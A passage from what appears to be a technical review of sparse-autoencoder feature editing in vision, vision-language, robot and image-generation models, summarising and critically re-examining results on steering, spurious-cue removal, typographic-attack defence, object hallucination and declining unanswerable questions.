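Suppose a feature has activation f on some patch and direction d. Researchers can edit it in three ways:

```
ablate:  new activation = 0
clamp:   new activation = s, whatever f was
add:     new activation = f + α
```

After editing a feature's activation, researchers decode the edited list of activations and put the result back into the model. But the rebuilt vector differs from the original even if they edit nothing. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced CLIP's final CLS token with its reconstruction and changed nothing else. The accuracy of ViT-B/32 on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, fell from 56.6% to 36.3%. A researcher who had also ablated a feature in that step could easily have blamed the whole drop on that feature.

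Stevens and colleagues avoid this problem by adding the reconstruction error back:

```
error = x − x̂
x′    = x̂′ + error = x + (new activation − f) d
```

Whatever the autoencoder missed stays in place, and the edit is a pure push along d. The size of the push depends on the type of edit and on how active the feature already was:

| Activation f | Ablate | Clamp to 10 | Add 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
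| 3 | −3d | +7d | +5d |
| 0 | no change | +10d | +5d |

Ablation tests whether the model relies on a feature in a particular image. Clamping and adding can also insert a feature where it was absent, but a strong push may produce activations unlike any the model normally computes. A push along d also moves the vector along every direction that overlaps with d. If a neighbouring direction has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with d, a push of 150 along d moves the vector 30 along that neighbour. In language models, *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that features with many close neighbours need a weaker push to change behaviour, because neighbours related to the same behaviour add to the effect.

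### Blue jays, sand and cars

Stevens and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise 200 bird species from CLIP's CLS token, with an accuracy of 79.9%. They then suppressed features in layer 11, the second-to-last layer, and recorded the new predictions:

| Bird in the picture | Suppressed feature | New prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Blue jay | Blue feathers | Clark's nutcracker |
| Tropical kingbird | Yellow feathers | Gray kingbird |
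| Canada warbler | Black necklace | Wilson's warbler |
| Purple finch | Red feathers | Field sparrow |

Each newly predicted species resembles the original but lacks the suppressed marking, as we would expect if the feature labels are correct. However, weakening the evidence for "blue jay" in almost any way might change the prediction to a similar bird. A useful control would be to suppress a different feature on the same bird, such as one for its beak, and check that the prediction changes in some other way.

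The team also edited DINOv2 features while a linear model labelled every patch of a scene. Suppressing a feature for sand changed the label of a beach to "earth, ground" and "water". Suppressing one for beds changed the bedspread's label to "table" but left the pillows labelled "pillow". Suppressing the "car" feature removed the cars from the labelled scene, along with the van, which the feature also responded to.

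Stevens and colleagues applied the edit to every patch, yet the rest of each scene hardly changed. They conclude that the features are functionally independent. Some of this precision is automatic, however, because ablating a feature does nothing on patches where it is inactive. They also found their examples by exploring with an interactive tool and report no success rate, so the examples show that such control is possible but not how common it is.

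### How many single features steer CLIP?

The 1,322 steerable features that Joseph and colleagues counted among 12,000 all come from layer 11 of CLIP ViT-B/32. The team clamped each feature in turn to 150 on every patch, because higher values made no further difference. The steerability score is the sum of the squared changes in CLIP's probabilities for 5,000 words:

```
S = average over images of  Σ over words (probability after − probability before)²
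```

The probabilities are normally spread thinly over many words. If the edit moves all of the probability to "dragon", the score is close to 1. If the edit spreads the probability evenly over n words, the score is about n × (1/n)² = 1/n, or 0.5 for two words and 0.05 for twenty. The team counted a feature as steerable if it scored above 0.10, which corresponds to about ten equally likely words, and 11% of the sample passed.

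The score measures how concentrated the effect is, but not whether it is the right one. Joseph and colleagues point out that a feature that promoted "carrot" and "organization" equally would score as well as one that promoted two closely related words. The score also ignores which images activate the feature. Their example of a feature with no matching word in the vocabulary promoted "sand", "desert", "beach" and "ground", with none dominant. They consider it coherent, although its ten strongest words also included "mouse" and "rings".

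The team also compared features with neurons, testing a quarter of each in layer 11. The features gave access to about 550 of the 5,000 words and the neurons to about 50. But the dictionary has 49,152 features and the layer has 768 neurons, so the team tested 64 times as many features as neurons. Per unit tested, the neurons gave access to nearly six times as many words. Joseph and colleagues report that similar proportions of features and neurons are steerable.

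The larger number of features is still useful to someone who wants to steer CLIP. Even if all 768 neurons reached new words at the same rate, they would cover only about 200 words. But the comparison doesn't show that the autoencoder found especially good directions. Testing 12,000 random directions in the same way would show how much of the coverage comes from having more directions.

### Removing a misleading cue

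A more practical test is whether removing features can correct a known fault. CLIP sometimes relies on an irrelevant cue, such as hair colour when it classifies celebrities in the CelebA photographs as men or women. In Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds, the background misleads CLIP when it classifies the birds as water birds or land birds.

Joseph and colleagues split the training images by whether the misleading cue was present. They then picked the features that were more active on average when it was, and ablated them all. They used separate validation images to choose how large the difference in activation had to be. A strict version aimed to improve both overall accuracy and accuracy on the worst group, meaning the combination of class and cue (such as blond men) that CLIP handles worst. A relaxed version accepted losses of up to 4% in the other groups. These are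 the best results for the worst group in any layer:

| Ablation | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, overall | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.78% | 92.78% | 22.43% | 68.81% |
| Neurons, strict | 78.89% | 92.78% | 22.43% | 68.81% |
| Features, strict | 81.11% | 93.61% | 24.61% | 68.99% |
| Neurons, relaxed | 80.56% | 93.47% | 22.43% | 68.81% |
| Features, relaxed | 86.67% | 94.72% | 36.60% | 70.07% |

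The paper's main results, the strict ones, are small. Judging by the reported percentages, the worst groups contain 180 and 642 images, so the strict gains amount to about 6 and 14 more correct answers. The CelebA figure is also the best of 58 combinations of layer and autoencoder, which probably makes the method look better than it is. For Waterbirds, the paper's main table lists an overall accuracy of 71.95% next to a worst-group accuracy of 24.61%, but the two figures come from different autoencoders. The autoencoder that reached 71.95% overall lowered worst-group accuracy to 21.65%.

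Chance is still an unlikely explanation for the gains. Ablating random features under the strict rule left worst-group accuracy on CelebA at exactly 77.78% in all 58 combinations, which also rules out reconstruction error as the cause. The gains under the relaxed rule are much larger, and overall accuracy improves too. The chosen features evidently carry some of the misleading information. On Waterbirds, though, CLIP still classifies only 36.6% of the worst group correctly, below the 50% expected from guessing, so the background is still causing errors.

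The best layer for Waterbirds was 2 under the strict rule and 5 under the relaxed one, compared with layers 7 to 9 for CelebA. Joseph and colleagues suggest that diffuse cues such as backgrounds are easier to isolate in early layers, before they mix with other information, while local cues such as blond hair are easier to isolate in later ones. This is plausible, but it rests on one example of each kind of cue.

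### Ignoring written words

Text in an image can also mislead CLIP. If someone writes "tiger" across a photograph of something else, the model may classify the picture as a tiger. To find the features responsible, the team added words to copies of ImageNet photographs and picked the features in CLIP's last layer that were more active on the copies than on the originals. They then added any feature whose direction had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with one already picked. This gave 495 features, about 1% of the dictionary.

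Ablating all 495 lowered accuracy on ImageNet photographs by only 0.7 percentage points. The team then tested the method on three collections of images with misleading words and compared it with Defense-Prefix, an earlier method that inserts a learned token before each class name on the text side of CLIP:

| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska et al. |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
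| Defense-Prefix | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Feature ablation | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

Joseph and colleagues claim state-of-the-art performance against such attacks in their abstract. On its own, feature ablation beats the earlier defence on only one of the three benchmarks, by 0.01, and loses on the other two. Combining the two methods gives the highest or joint-highest score on all three, but clearly beats both separate methods only on the last benchmark.

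The result is stronger as evidence of control than as a record. Removing these features raised accuracy from 0.54 to 0.79 with little harm to performance on ordinary photographs, so they carry much of the influence of written words. The experiment can't show what any one of them does, because the team removed them all together.

### Amplifying an image's own features

Chatzoudis and colleagues developed a method called Visual Sparse Steering that doesn't require anyone to choose features. It takes the features that are already active in an image's final CLS token and strengthens them all by the same factor γ:

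```
v  = decoded vector with activations γf  −  decoded vector with activations f
x′ = x + λv        (then rescaled to the original length of x)
```

Subtracting one decoded vector from the other cancels the decoder's bias, and adding the difference to x preserves the original token. The autoencoder trains on unlabelled images from the collection, and CLIP's weights stay fixed.

With an autoencoder trained for each collection, the method raised ViT-B/32's accuracy on all nine collections tested, by 0.5 to 3.5 percentage points. The largest gain for any model was 4.1 points, for ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-100. Some classes gained far more than the average. For example, accuracy on tractors, which CLIP often mistook for lawn mowers, rose from 55% to 80%.

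The method was less reliable when the team trained one shared autoencoder on CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and the CUB bird photographs together. These are some of the results for ViT-B/32:

| Images | CLIP alone | Steered, own autoencoder | Steered, shared autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.1% | 64.5% | 64.6% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 56.6% | 58.1% | 59.7% |
| CUB (birds) | 51.8% | 52.7% | 48.8% |
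| SUN (scenes) | 51.8% | 54.8% | 45.8% |
| Aircraft | 24.9% | 27.7% | 18.6% |

On the bird images, the shared autoencoder reconstructed CLIP's tokens worse than predicting the average token would have. The team therefore added a rule that skips steering for any image with a high reconstruction error. This removed the losses, but mostly by not steering images in the difficult collections. Even with the most permissive threshold, the method steered only 0.2% of the aircraft images.

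Steering more layers also made the results worse. On CIFAR-100, ViT-B/16 scored 68.1% when the team steered the last layer, 65.7% with the last two and 59.4% with the last three, which is below the 64.0% it scored without steering. Changes in earlier layers probably compound as they pass through later ones.

### Why amplification helps

The team's explanation comes from rewriting the formula. Strengthening every active feature by the same factor is equivalent to

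```
x′ = x + α (x − b) + α (x̂ − x),    where α = λ(γ − 1)
```

Here b is the decoder's bias, which starts training as the average token. If the reconstruction is good, the last term is small, and the method moves each image away from the average. On CIFAR-100, the best settings were λ = 2.1 and γ = 1.5, which makes α 1.05 and roughly doubles each image's distance from the average.

Suppose the average token is (10, 0) and an image's token is (11, 2). With α = 1, the token becomes (12, 4). Its angle from the average grows from about 10 to 18 degrees, so the image's difference from the average has more influence on the cosine similarities CLIP uses to choose a caption. This could help CLIP tell a tractor from a lawn mower.

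If the explanation is right, the individual features hardly matter. With perfect reconstruction they disappear from the formula, and anyone could compute the same shift from the average token without an autoencoder. Chatzoudis and colleagues didn't test that simpler version. Their accuracy on CIFAR-100 stayed between 64.1% and 64.6% across 13 combinations of dictionary size and sparsity, which also suggests that the details of the dictionary are unimportant. However, the steering vectors from different autoencoders had cosine similarities as low as 0.14, which doesn't fit the explanation, because vectors that all pointed away from the same average should be much more alike.

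To find out how much a more careful choice of features could improve accuracy, the team retrieved 50 similar training images for each test image. They then strengthened the features typical of the retrieved images in one class and weakened those typical of the others. When they used the retrieved images' true labels, accuracy rose by up to 21.4 points. They conclude that the useful features exist but are difficult to select.

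But the same procedure worked about as well with plain CLIP vectors in place of features. With ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-100, plain vectors reached 84.1%, compared with 85.4% for features, and on Tiny-ImageNet they did better than features for both models. Most of the gain must therefore come from the neighbours and their labels. Features had a clearer advantage on the bird photographs when CLIP's own guesses replaced the true labels. Steering with features then raised the accuracy of ViT-B/32 from 51.8% to 52.8%, while steering with plain vectors lowered it to 47.9%.

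### Does what activates a feature predict what it does?

Researchers who name a feature after its most activating images expect editing the feature to have an effect that matches the name. An early report on CLIP, *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*, found that the effect matched for many features. When it doesn't, the name may be wrong. Han and colleagues describe a "roaring face" feature that seems to respond to an open mouth but does so only when eyes and a nose are also present.

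A feature's name might correctly describe when the feature is active but still fail to predict what changing it does. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied language-model features named after the passages that activated them, in which an AI gives disclaimers about itself. At some strengths, steering with these features switched one model to a contemplative tone and another to speaking as "we".

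Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, compared names and effects for all 65,536 features in a dictionary for CLIP ViT-L/14. They gave each feature the best-fitting name from a list of 1,197 concepts and scored the fit. They then clamped the feature while CLIP processed a blank white image, had LLaVA describe the image in one word, and scored how close that word was to the name. Dividing the features at the average of each score gives four groups:

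| | Effect matches the name well | Effect matches poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Name fits the activations well | 12,348 | 13,022 |
| Name fits poorly | 16,403 | 23,763 |

Of the features with well-fitting names, 49% had a matching effect, compared with 41% of the others. By these measures, a name's fit only weakly predicts whether changing the feature will have a matching effect. The cutoffs are arbitrary, and one word from LLaVA is a crude summary of an effect. The 16,403 features in the lower left group are also puzzling, because LLaVA's answers were close to their names even though those names were rated as poor fits. The measure of fit may underrate some good names.

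In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) edited a feature in DINOv3 or SigLIP 2, added back the reconstruction error, and used a separately trained decoder to turn the edited patch vectors into a picture. The images that most activated one feature showed birds with pale tails, but many of the birds were also in flight or had prominent tails. When the researchers strengthened the feature, the tail in the picture turned white, which suggests that the feature represents the colour.

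To test whether such pictures help in general, the team gave GPT-5.6-Terra evidence about a feature and asked which of two new images activated it more. Each collection had 1,000 features with five pairs of images each, and guessing would be right half the time. These are the results for DINOv3:

| Evidence | Birds | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
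| Most activating images | 66.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| The same, plus edited pictures | 68.2% | 68.4% | 71.4% |
| Most and least activating images | 73.0% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| The same, plus edited pictures | 74.8% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

Adding edited pictures to both kinds of example improved the predictions in seven of eight combinations of encoder and image collection. The gain was never more than 1.8 points, far less than the gain from showing images that don't activate the feature. A feature's effect is therefore related to what activates it, and the edited pictures contain a little information that the examples lack.

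In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) steered a feature while the model processed an empty image, and had a language model describe what appeared to be in the image. They also found the two kinds of evidence complementary, since the best explanations came from combining steering with the images that most activated the feature.

Gu and colleagues also checked whether each edit changed the target feature in the intended direction. Edits to features of patch tokens did so only 64.4% of the time. Some of these failures may be due to the picture decoder, and the team attributes the failures to limits of both the decoder and the autoencoders.

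The figure was 87.0% for features of the CLS token. To change a CLS feature, the team combined the directions of many patch features, weighting each by how strongly it influenced that target feature. The method calculates the edit from its expected effect on the target, which makes agreement more likely. The edits changed the target more selectively than a plain gradient did only when they combined at least 32 patch features.

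The patch features that contributed to one CLS feature represented different things, including colour and shape. The most influential was an "Elsewhere" feature, which is active around an object but not on it. Fel and colleagues found features of this kind in DINOv2. These experiments measured changes in pictures and activations, and Gu and colleagues didn't test whether the edits also changed which species or car a classifier recognised.

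## Can features steer what multimodal language models say and do?

LLaVA's language model depends on CLIP's patch vectors, so researchers can edit those vectors to make LLaVA describe a pencil that isn't in the picture or leave out a knife that is. Others edit features inside the language model to make it invent fewer objects or decline questions it can't answer. These edits usually change the output in the intended direction, but the size of the effect varies widely between benchmarks, and some simpler methods do about as well.

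### Adding a pencil and removing a knife

In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach and colleagues steered LLaVA-1.5 using a Matryoshka autoencoder with 65,536 features, trained on patch tokens from layer 22 of CLIP ViT-L/14. They placed it between CLIP and the language model, set one feature to the same value on every patch, and passed the reconstructed vectors to the language model. They did not change the model's weights or the user's prompt.

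In one test, researchers gave LLaVA a blank white image and asked for a short love poem. Without steering, the poem was about love and mentioned the colour white. As they raised the activation of a feature for pencils, the poem took on attributes of pencils, and at the highest setting it was entirely about pencils.

Clamping an object's feature to a negative value can remove the object from LLaVA's description of a photograph. Activations in this autoencoder are normally zero or higher, so a negative value pushes every patch vector away from the feature's direction, whereas ablation would only set the feature to zero. With a photograph of knives and strawberries on a cutting board, LLaVA first mistook the knives for wooden utensils and then stopped mentioning them, while still describing the board and the strawberries. With another photograph, it described a laptop as a computer monitor and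 then stopped mentioning it.

For a broader test, the team asked LLaVA to name what was in the image in one word and clamped one feature at a time to 100. They then used CLIP to compare the answer with the 16 images that most activated the feature:

| Input | Similarity without steering | Similarity with steering |
|---|---|---|
| White image, 1,000 features | 0.212 | 0.259 |
| 1,000 ImageNet photographs, 10 features | 0.211 | 0.263 |

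On the same measure, ImageNet photographs score an average of 0.185 with a random class name and 0.283 with the correct one. Steering on the white image therefore moved the average answer from 28% to 76% of the way between a random match and a correct one. This gain is 48% of the range, not about 22% as the paper states. The 22% figure is the increase relative to the unsteered score (0.047 / 0.212).

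This is a large effect for a change to one feature, but the team steered only the first 1,000 features in one test and the first 10 in the other. In a Matryoshka dictionary, these all belong to the most general group, which tends to have lower MonoSemanticity scores, so the results may not be typical of the other features.

The test also doesn't measure damage to other answers. A model that replied "pencil" to every question would get a high score for the pencil feature. Pach and colleagues suggest that suppression could filter out harmful content before it reaches the language model. To rely on such a filter, developers would need to know how reliably suppression removes the unwanted concept and whether LLaVA still answers unrelated questions correctly, such as how many strawberries are in an image.

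### Adding concepts that the dictionary lacks

Steering LLaVA requires a feature with an accurate name and an effect that matches that name. Only 19% of the CLIP features that Kulkarni and colleagues scored were above average on both measures.

In the paper's appendix, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues also used the average steering score of CLIP's own neurons as the cutoff. About 73% of the features passed, and 29% both passed and had a name that fit well. Most features therefore steer LLaVA better than the average CLIP neuron does, though their names are often unreliable.

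A dictionary may also lack a feature for the concept a user wants. Kulkarni and colleagues gave each feature its best-fitting name from a list and counted how many of the names they used. The features covered 96% of a list of 1,197 visual concepts, but only 73% and 55% of two longer lists related to ImageNet, the dataset they trained the autoencoder on. These figures probably overstate the gaps. Each feature gets only one name, so if "sofa" always fits slightly better than "couch", "couch" will seem missing.

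Their solution, the concept bottleneck sparse autoencoder, has two steps. The first adds up each feature's scores for name and effect and removes the features with the lowest totals. The second adds one new unit for each listed concept that the remaining features don't cover. The team trains these units to match CLIP's prediction of whether the concept is in the image, to restore the reconstruction quality lost in the first step, and to have the right effect when used for steering. The final autoencoder has about 32,000 units, roughly half the original number.

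| Dictionary | Fit of names | Steering score, white image | ImageNet accuracy with rebuilt vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original autoencoder | 0.154 | 0.203 | 74.1% |
| Pruned, with concept units | 0.244 | 0.250 | 73.8% |
| Concept units only | 0.308 | 0.232 | not given |

Much of this improvement is automatic, because removing the lowest-scoring features raises the average of the rest. The new units steered LLaVA better than the discarded features but worse than the ones the team kept, so adding them slightly lowers the average steering score. They improve coverage, because a user can ask for a concept by name instead of hoping that training found it.

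A unit that steers one model well may not steer another. The steering scores of 1,329 concept units for LLaVA had a correlation of only 0.06 with the scores of units for the same concepts in an image generator. The two models use different versions and layers of CLIP, which could explain some of the mismatch.

### Reducing invented objects

Multimodal language models sometimes describe objects that aren't in the image, partly because they have learned that certain objects tend to appear together. In *SAVE*, Park, Yoo and colleagues (2025) searched the residual stream of LLaVA-1.6's language model for a feature that could reduce these errors.

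To find the feature, they asked the model 10,000 questions of the form "Is there a zebra in the image?" The object was present in half of the cases. For the other half, according to the supplement to the conference version, *SAVE* (2026), GPT-3.5 listed objects that were likely to appear in such a scene. The team then scored each feature:

```
separation = share of correct answers on which the feature is active
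             − share of wrong answers on which it is active
```

A feature that is active on 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones scores 0.5. The team added a fixed multiple of the highest-scoring feature's direction to the residual stream. They call this feature a visual understanding feature, although the score measures only how much more often it is active when the model is right than when it is wrong.

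The direction used for steering affects how often LLaVA-1.6 invents objects in its captions. Without steering, 31.2% of captions mentioned at least one invented object. Steering with the chosen feature reduced this to 21.4%, while steering with each of five random features gave an average of 31.0%. Steering with the feature most associated with wrong answers raised it to 38.0%.

The gains were much smaller on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about objects. These are the results for three models, using POPE's hardest questions, which ask about absent objects that often occur with those in the picture:

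| Model | Captions with an invented object | Accuracy on POPE, hardest questions | Score on MMHal-Bench, open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 31.2% → 21.4% | 85.9% → 86.4% | 2.88 → 3.12 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 34.2% → 28.0% | 84.7% → 84.8% | 2.83 → 3.21 |
| Qwen2-VL | 40.0% → 20.2% | 86.7% → 85.2% | 3.31 → 3.70 |

This is surprising, because the team chose the feature using questions much like POPE's. Steering may make captions more cautious without improving the model's ability to recognise objects. A caption that mentions fewer objects is less likely to include an invented one, so a better caption score could reflect either caution or better perception. The improvement on MMHal-Bench, which uses open questions about images, is some evidence that steering doesn't merely make the model say less.

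Park and colleagues report that their method, SAVE, outperforms earlier methods that need no retraining. On LLaVA-1.6, SAVE had the lowest share of captions with invented objects among the six methods compared. On LLaVA-NeXT, however, the Devils method reduced that share to 21.4%, compared with 28.0% for SAVE, although Devils also lowered the MMHal-Bench score to 2.22.

Lyu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Hallucination Analysis and Mitigation in LVLMs via Contrastive Neuron Steering*, intervened earlier, in the image encoder. Their method chooses different features for every image by comparing it with a noisy copy:

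```
new activation = z(clean) + λ × ( z(clean) − z(noisy) )
```

The method strengthens features whose activation falls when noise is added and suppresses those whose activation rises. With λ = 1, a feature that falls from 5 to 2 gets a new activation of 8, and one that rises from 1 to 4 gets −2. The method leaves out ten features that are among the most active on every image and seem to represent only general textures and colours.

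On POPE's hardest questions, the method raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 75.9% to 79.2%, and it raised accuracy by about three points in four other models. The share of captions with an invented object fell from 55.1% to 51.2%. Four earlier methods did slightly better on captions, with shares between 49.6% and 51.0%. Adding the new method to three of them reduced their shares further, to between 48.2% and 49.6%.

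These gains can't come from LLaVA saying less. On AMBER, another captioning benchmark, the share of real objects it mentioned rose from 51.0% to 52.4%, while the share of responses with invented content fell from 36.4% to 34.7%. The improvements are modest, but there is little sign of damage elsewhere. Scores on four general benchmarks also rose slightly, and answers took only 14% longer.

Lyu and colleagues' explanation of why models invent objects is less well supported. They trace the problem mainly to disrupted or spurious image-specific features. Ablating those features lowered accuracy on POPE's easiest questions from 84.6% to 63.1%, whereas ablating random features outside the 20 most active barely changed it. But ablating the image-specific features removes most of the model's information about the picture, so accuracy would fall whatever normally causes the errors. The random features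 were also a weak control, because many of them were probably already inactive.

When LLaVA called a black apple red, a feature for red strawberries was strongly active, and suppressing it changed the answer to black. This links one error to one feature, but it doesn't show how many errors arise this way.

### Declining to answer, and what it costs

A model should sometimes decline to answer, as when someone asks about the colour of a car in a picture without cars. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) steered LLaVA-1.6 towards declining such questions. They turned 5,000 ordinary questions about images into 20,000 unanswerable versions by swapping the image, asking about an absent object, adding a false premise or removing the correct option. Every question included "Unanswerable" as a choice.

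They looked for features that were more active when the model correctly declined than when it correctly answered, and for features with the opposite pattern. The steering vector uses three of each:

```
push = α × g × (sum of 3 "decline" directions − sum of 3 "answer" directions)
g    = 1 / (1 + exp( −(u − τ) / T ))
```

Here u is the average activation of the "decline" features on the current question. The team set τ halfway between the typical values of u for declined and answered questions, and T to a quarter of the distance between those values. A typical declined question therefore gets 88% of the full push, and a typical answered one gets 12%. This gate is meant to stop the model from refusing every question.

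The main test was UNK-VQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with four options, one of which is "Unanswerable". The last column is the harmonic mean, which is low if either of the other two figures is low:

| Method | Answerable questions correct | Unanswerable questions declined | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 37.5% | 33.2% | 35.2% |
| Instruction to decline when unsure | 6.1% | 93.8% | 11.5% |
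| Rejecting answers the model itself doubts | 30.4% | 48.5% | 37.3% |
| Steering without an autoencoder | 33.1% | 45.2% | 38.2% |
| Dr. No | 31.5% | 50.3% | 38.7% |

With steering, the model correctly declined 17 more out of 100 unanswerable questions and correctly answered six fewer out of 100 answerable ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on the use. It may suit a medical assistant, for which a wrong answer is worse than none. But LLaVA was already weak on this test, and steering brought its accuracy on answerable questions closer to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

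The features work, and the choice of features matters, since random ones gave a harmonic mean of only 35.6%. But on this benchmark they add little to what cruder methods achieve. Steering directly in the residual stream, without an autoencoder, came within half a point of Dr. No. Raising the score of the "Unanswerable" option before the model chose could reach 38.0%, although the setting picked in advance gave 36.3%.

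Hasanov and colleagues also used MM-UPD, which pairs each solvable problem with an unsolvable version and gives credit only if the model handles both correctly. When the question didn't fit the image, steering raised the score from 53.4% to 57.6%, the best result of any method. When only the correct option was missing, steering raised the score from 24.6% to 30.2%, but rejecting low-probability answers reached 41.3%. Averaged over all three parts of the benchmark, that simpler method scored 48.1% and steering scored 44.4%.

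The likely reason is that a question with a missing option still makes sense for the image, so features that respond to mismatches aren't very active. The training questions included some with missing options, but the team looked for "decline" features only among questions the model had already declined correctly, which may have left few examples with missing options.

In *NeuronEye*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) chose which features to strengthen based on the question. They sorted a vision-language model's features into 64 groups, such as people or clothing, and trained a small network to pick the groups relevant to each question. On CV-Bench, a test of visual reasoning, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy rose from 78.5% to 81.6% overall, and by 9.5 points on questions about distance. LLaVA-1.6 gained 12.1 points on spatial relations but lost 8.3 on counting and 3.3 on judging depth. The method also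 trains new modules that alter the image tokens, so the gains may not come from the features alone.

### Steering robots

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, trained more than 520 sparse autoencoders on five such models and tested them mostly in simulation. Success is easy to define because the robot either completes the task or doesn't.

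Before editing any feature, the team had to find out whether the robot still worked with rebuilt activations. The answer depended on how they treated the tokens that represent upcoming movements. One type of autoencoder rebuilt each token separately, and the other worked on their average. These are the success rates with each type:

| Model | Each token separately | Average of the tokens |
|---|---|---|
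| π0.5 | 81% | 3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 80% | 7% |
| X-VLA | 51% | 80% |
| SmolVLA | 67% | 66% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 80% | 83% |

In π0.5, averaging 50 movement tokens removes the difference between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task. The robot failed almost every time, even though the autoencoder explained at least 95% of the variance. Good reconstruction scores therefore don't guarantee that a robot will still behave normally. In OpenVLA-OFT, adding the reconstruction error back kept averaging from causing a collapse.

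Ablating a single feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of the combinations of concept and task, depending on the model. Grant and colleagues think this is because several features represent the same concept, so the others can compensate.

In other cases, removing (ablating) one feature was enough to make the robot fail its task. In most of the layers that generate movements in π0.5 and GR00T, at least 40% of the ablations lowered the success rate by 50 percentage points or more. In almost every layer of the other three models, fewer than 10% did. Such a failure shows that the model depends on the feature, but not that the feature has the meaning its name suggests, since removing almost any essential part of the computation would also make the robot fail.

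Other teams have steered robots in more specific ways. Grant and colleagues report that Swann and colleagues used features of π0.5 to influence which object a real robot chose when given no instruction, and that Khan and colleagues controlled a gripper with an autoencoder trained on text.

In their own study, Grant and colleagues got their most striking result without using features. They recorded all the activations in two late layers of π0.5's movement generator during one task and inserted them while the robot faced a different scene and instruction. The robot's movements matched the recorded task more closely than the requested one 99.6% of the time. The figures for SmolVLA and GR00T were 52% and 57%, not far above an even split, but the insertion still stopped both models from completing the requested task.

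The team repeated the experiment on a real robot arm, with the object moved 10 to 15 centimetres from its position in the recorded task. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the old position and closed on empty air or picked up the wrong block. The inserted activations evidently specified a place rather than an object. Grant and colleagues argue that steering a single feature could not have revealed this, because each object was always in the same place during training, so a feature that seems to represent the object might instead represent its position.

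## Can features control what image generators draw?

Researchers can turn a dress red or remove a painting style from a picture by adjusting features. Removing an object is harder. Adjusting a feature strongly enough to make a horse disappear often leaves grey blobs or ghostly outlines. The pictures are much cleaner when researchers use the same features only to find the horse, then overwrite the patches it occupies.

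### How a diffusion model works

Most of this research uses diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. During training, each value in a compressed version of an image is mixed with random noise, and the network learns to predict the noise:

```
noisy value = a × image value + s × noise value
```

If a is 0.6 and s is 0.8, an image value of 0.5 and a noise value of 1 give 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.1. If the network correctly predicts the noise, subtracting 0.8 from 1.1 and dividing by 0.6 recovers 0.5. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise, then repeatedly predicts the noise and removes part of it, often for 20 to 50 steps. The prompt influences every step through cross-attention, which lets each position in the image collect information from the prompt's word vectors.

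Many diffusion models use a U-Net, which shrinks a grid of vectors, processes the small grid and enlarges it again. Some of its blocks contain transformer layers with cross-attention. Researchers usually attach a sparse autoencoder to one of these blocks and train it on either the block's output or its update (the output minus the input). A diffusion transformer has a stack of similar layers instead, so the autoencoder can rebuild the residual stream after one layer, as in a vision transformer. In both cases, researchers make their edits inside the generator, whereas Kulkarni and colleagues steered a generator through CLIP features.

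### Editing SDXL Turbo block by block

Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, studied SDXL Turbo, a U-Net model that needs only one to four steps. They trained autoencoders on the updates of the four cross-attention blocks, out of 11, that had the most influence on the picture. Their best dictionaries had 5,120 features per block, with 160 active at each position. By adding and removing features, they found that the blocks have different roles:

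| Block | Apparent role |
|---|---|
| down.2.1 | Overall composition |
| mid.0 | Unclear; edits have little effect |
| up.0.0 | Objects and local details |
| up.0.1 | Colour, texture and style |

To measure control, the team generated two pictures from the same noise, using prompts that differed in one respect, such as "pig" and "bunny". They located the animal in each picture, then generated the bunny again while removing some of its features and adding some of the pig's. A good edit should bring the picture closer to the pig prompt, as measured by CLIP, while changing little else.

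Features did this better than neurons in eight of nine kinds of edit, including changes of object, colour and style. The exception was object deletion, where the object often moved to another part of the picture instead of disappearing. Features also did better than copying the blocks' whole updates from one picture to the other, although Surkov and colleagues call that simple method highly effective. Each kind of edit had only 20 to 47 examples. The prompts in each pair were also nearly identical, which probably explains why the test rarely selected features from the composition block.

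The autoencoders were trained on one-step generation but also worked on SDXL, the slower model from which SDXL Turbo derives. SDXL normally runs twice at every step, with and without the prompt, and exaggerates the difference:

```
prediction = without prompt + w × (with prompt − without prompt)
```

If an edit shifts both predictions by e, the difference between them stays the same, so the result shifts only by e. The team therefore added the feature in the run with the prompt and subtracted it in the other. If the two shifts are equal and opposite, the result shifts by −e + 2we, which is 9e when w is 5.

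### Choosing a feature from a text description

These edits took their features from a finished picture of the desired result, which a user normally doesn't have. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Scope*, instead chose features from a text description. They worked with the diffusion transformers SANA-Sprint, Nitro-1-PixArt and the slower SANA.

For each feature, the method takes the 64 image patches that activate it most, one from each of 64 images, and averages their SigLIP 2 vectors. It then searches for the feature whose average best matches a description. Searching for "red dress" alone tended to find features for dresses, so the method subtracts the vector for "dress" from the vector for "red dress". This subtraction improved the average result in all 45 comparisons.

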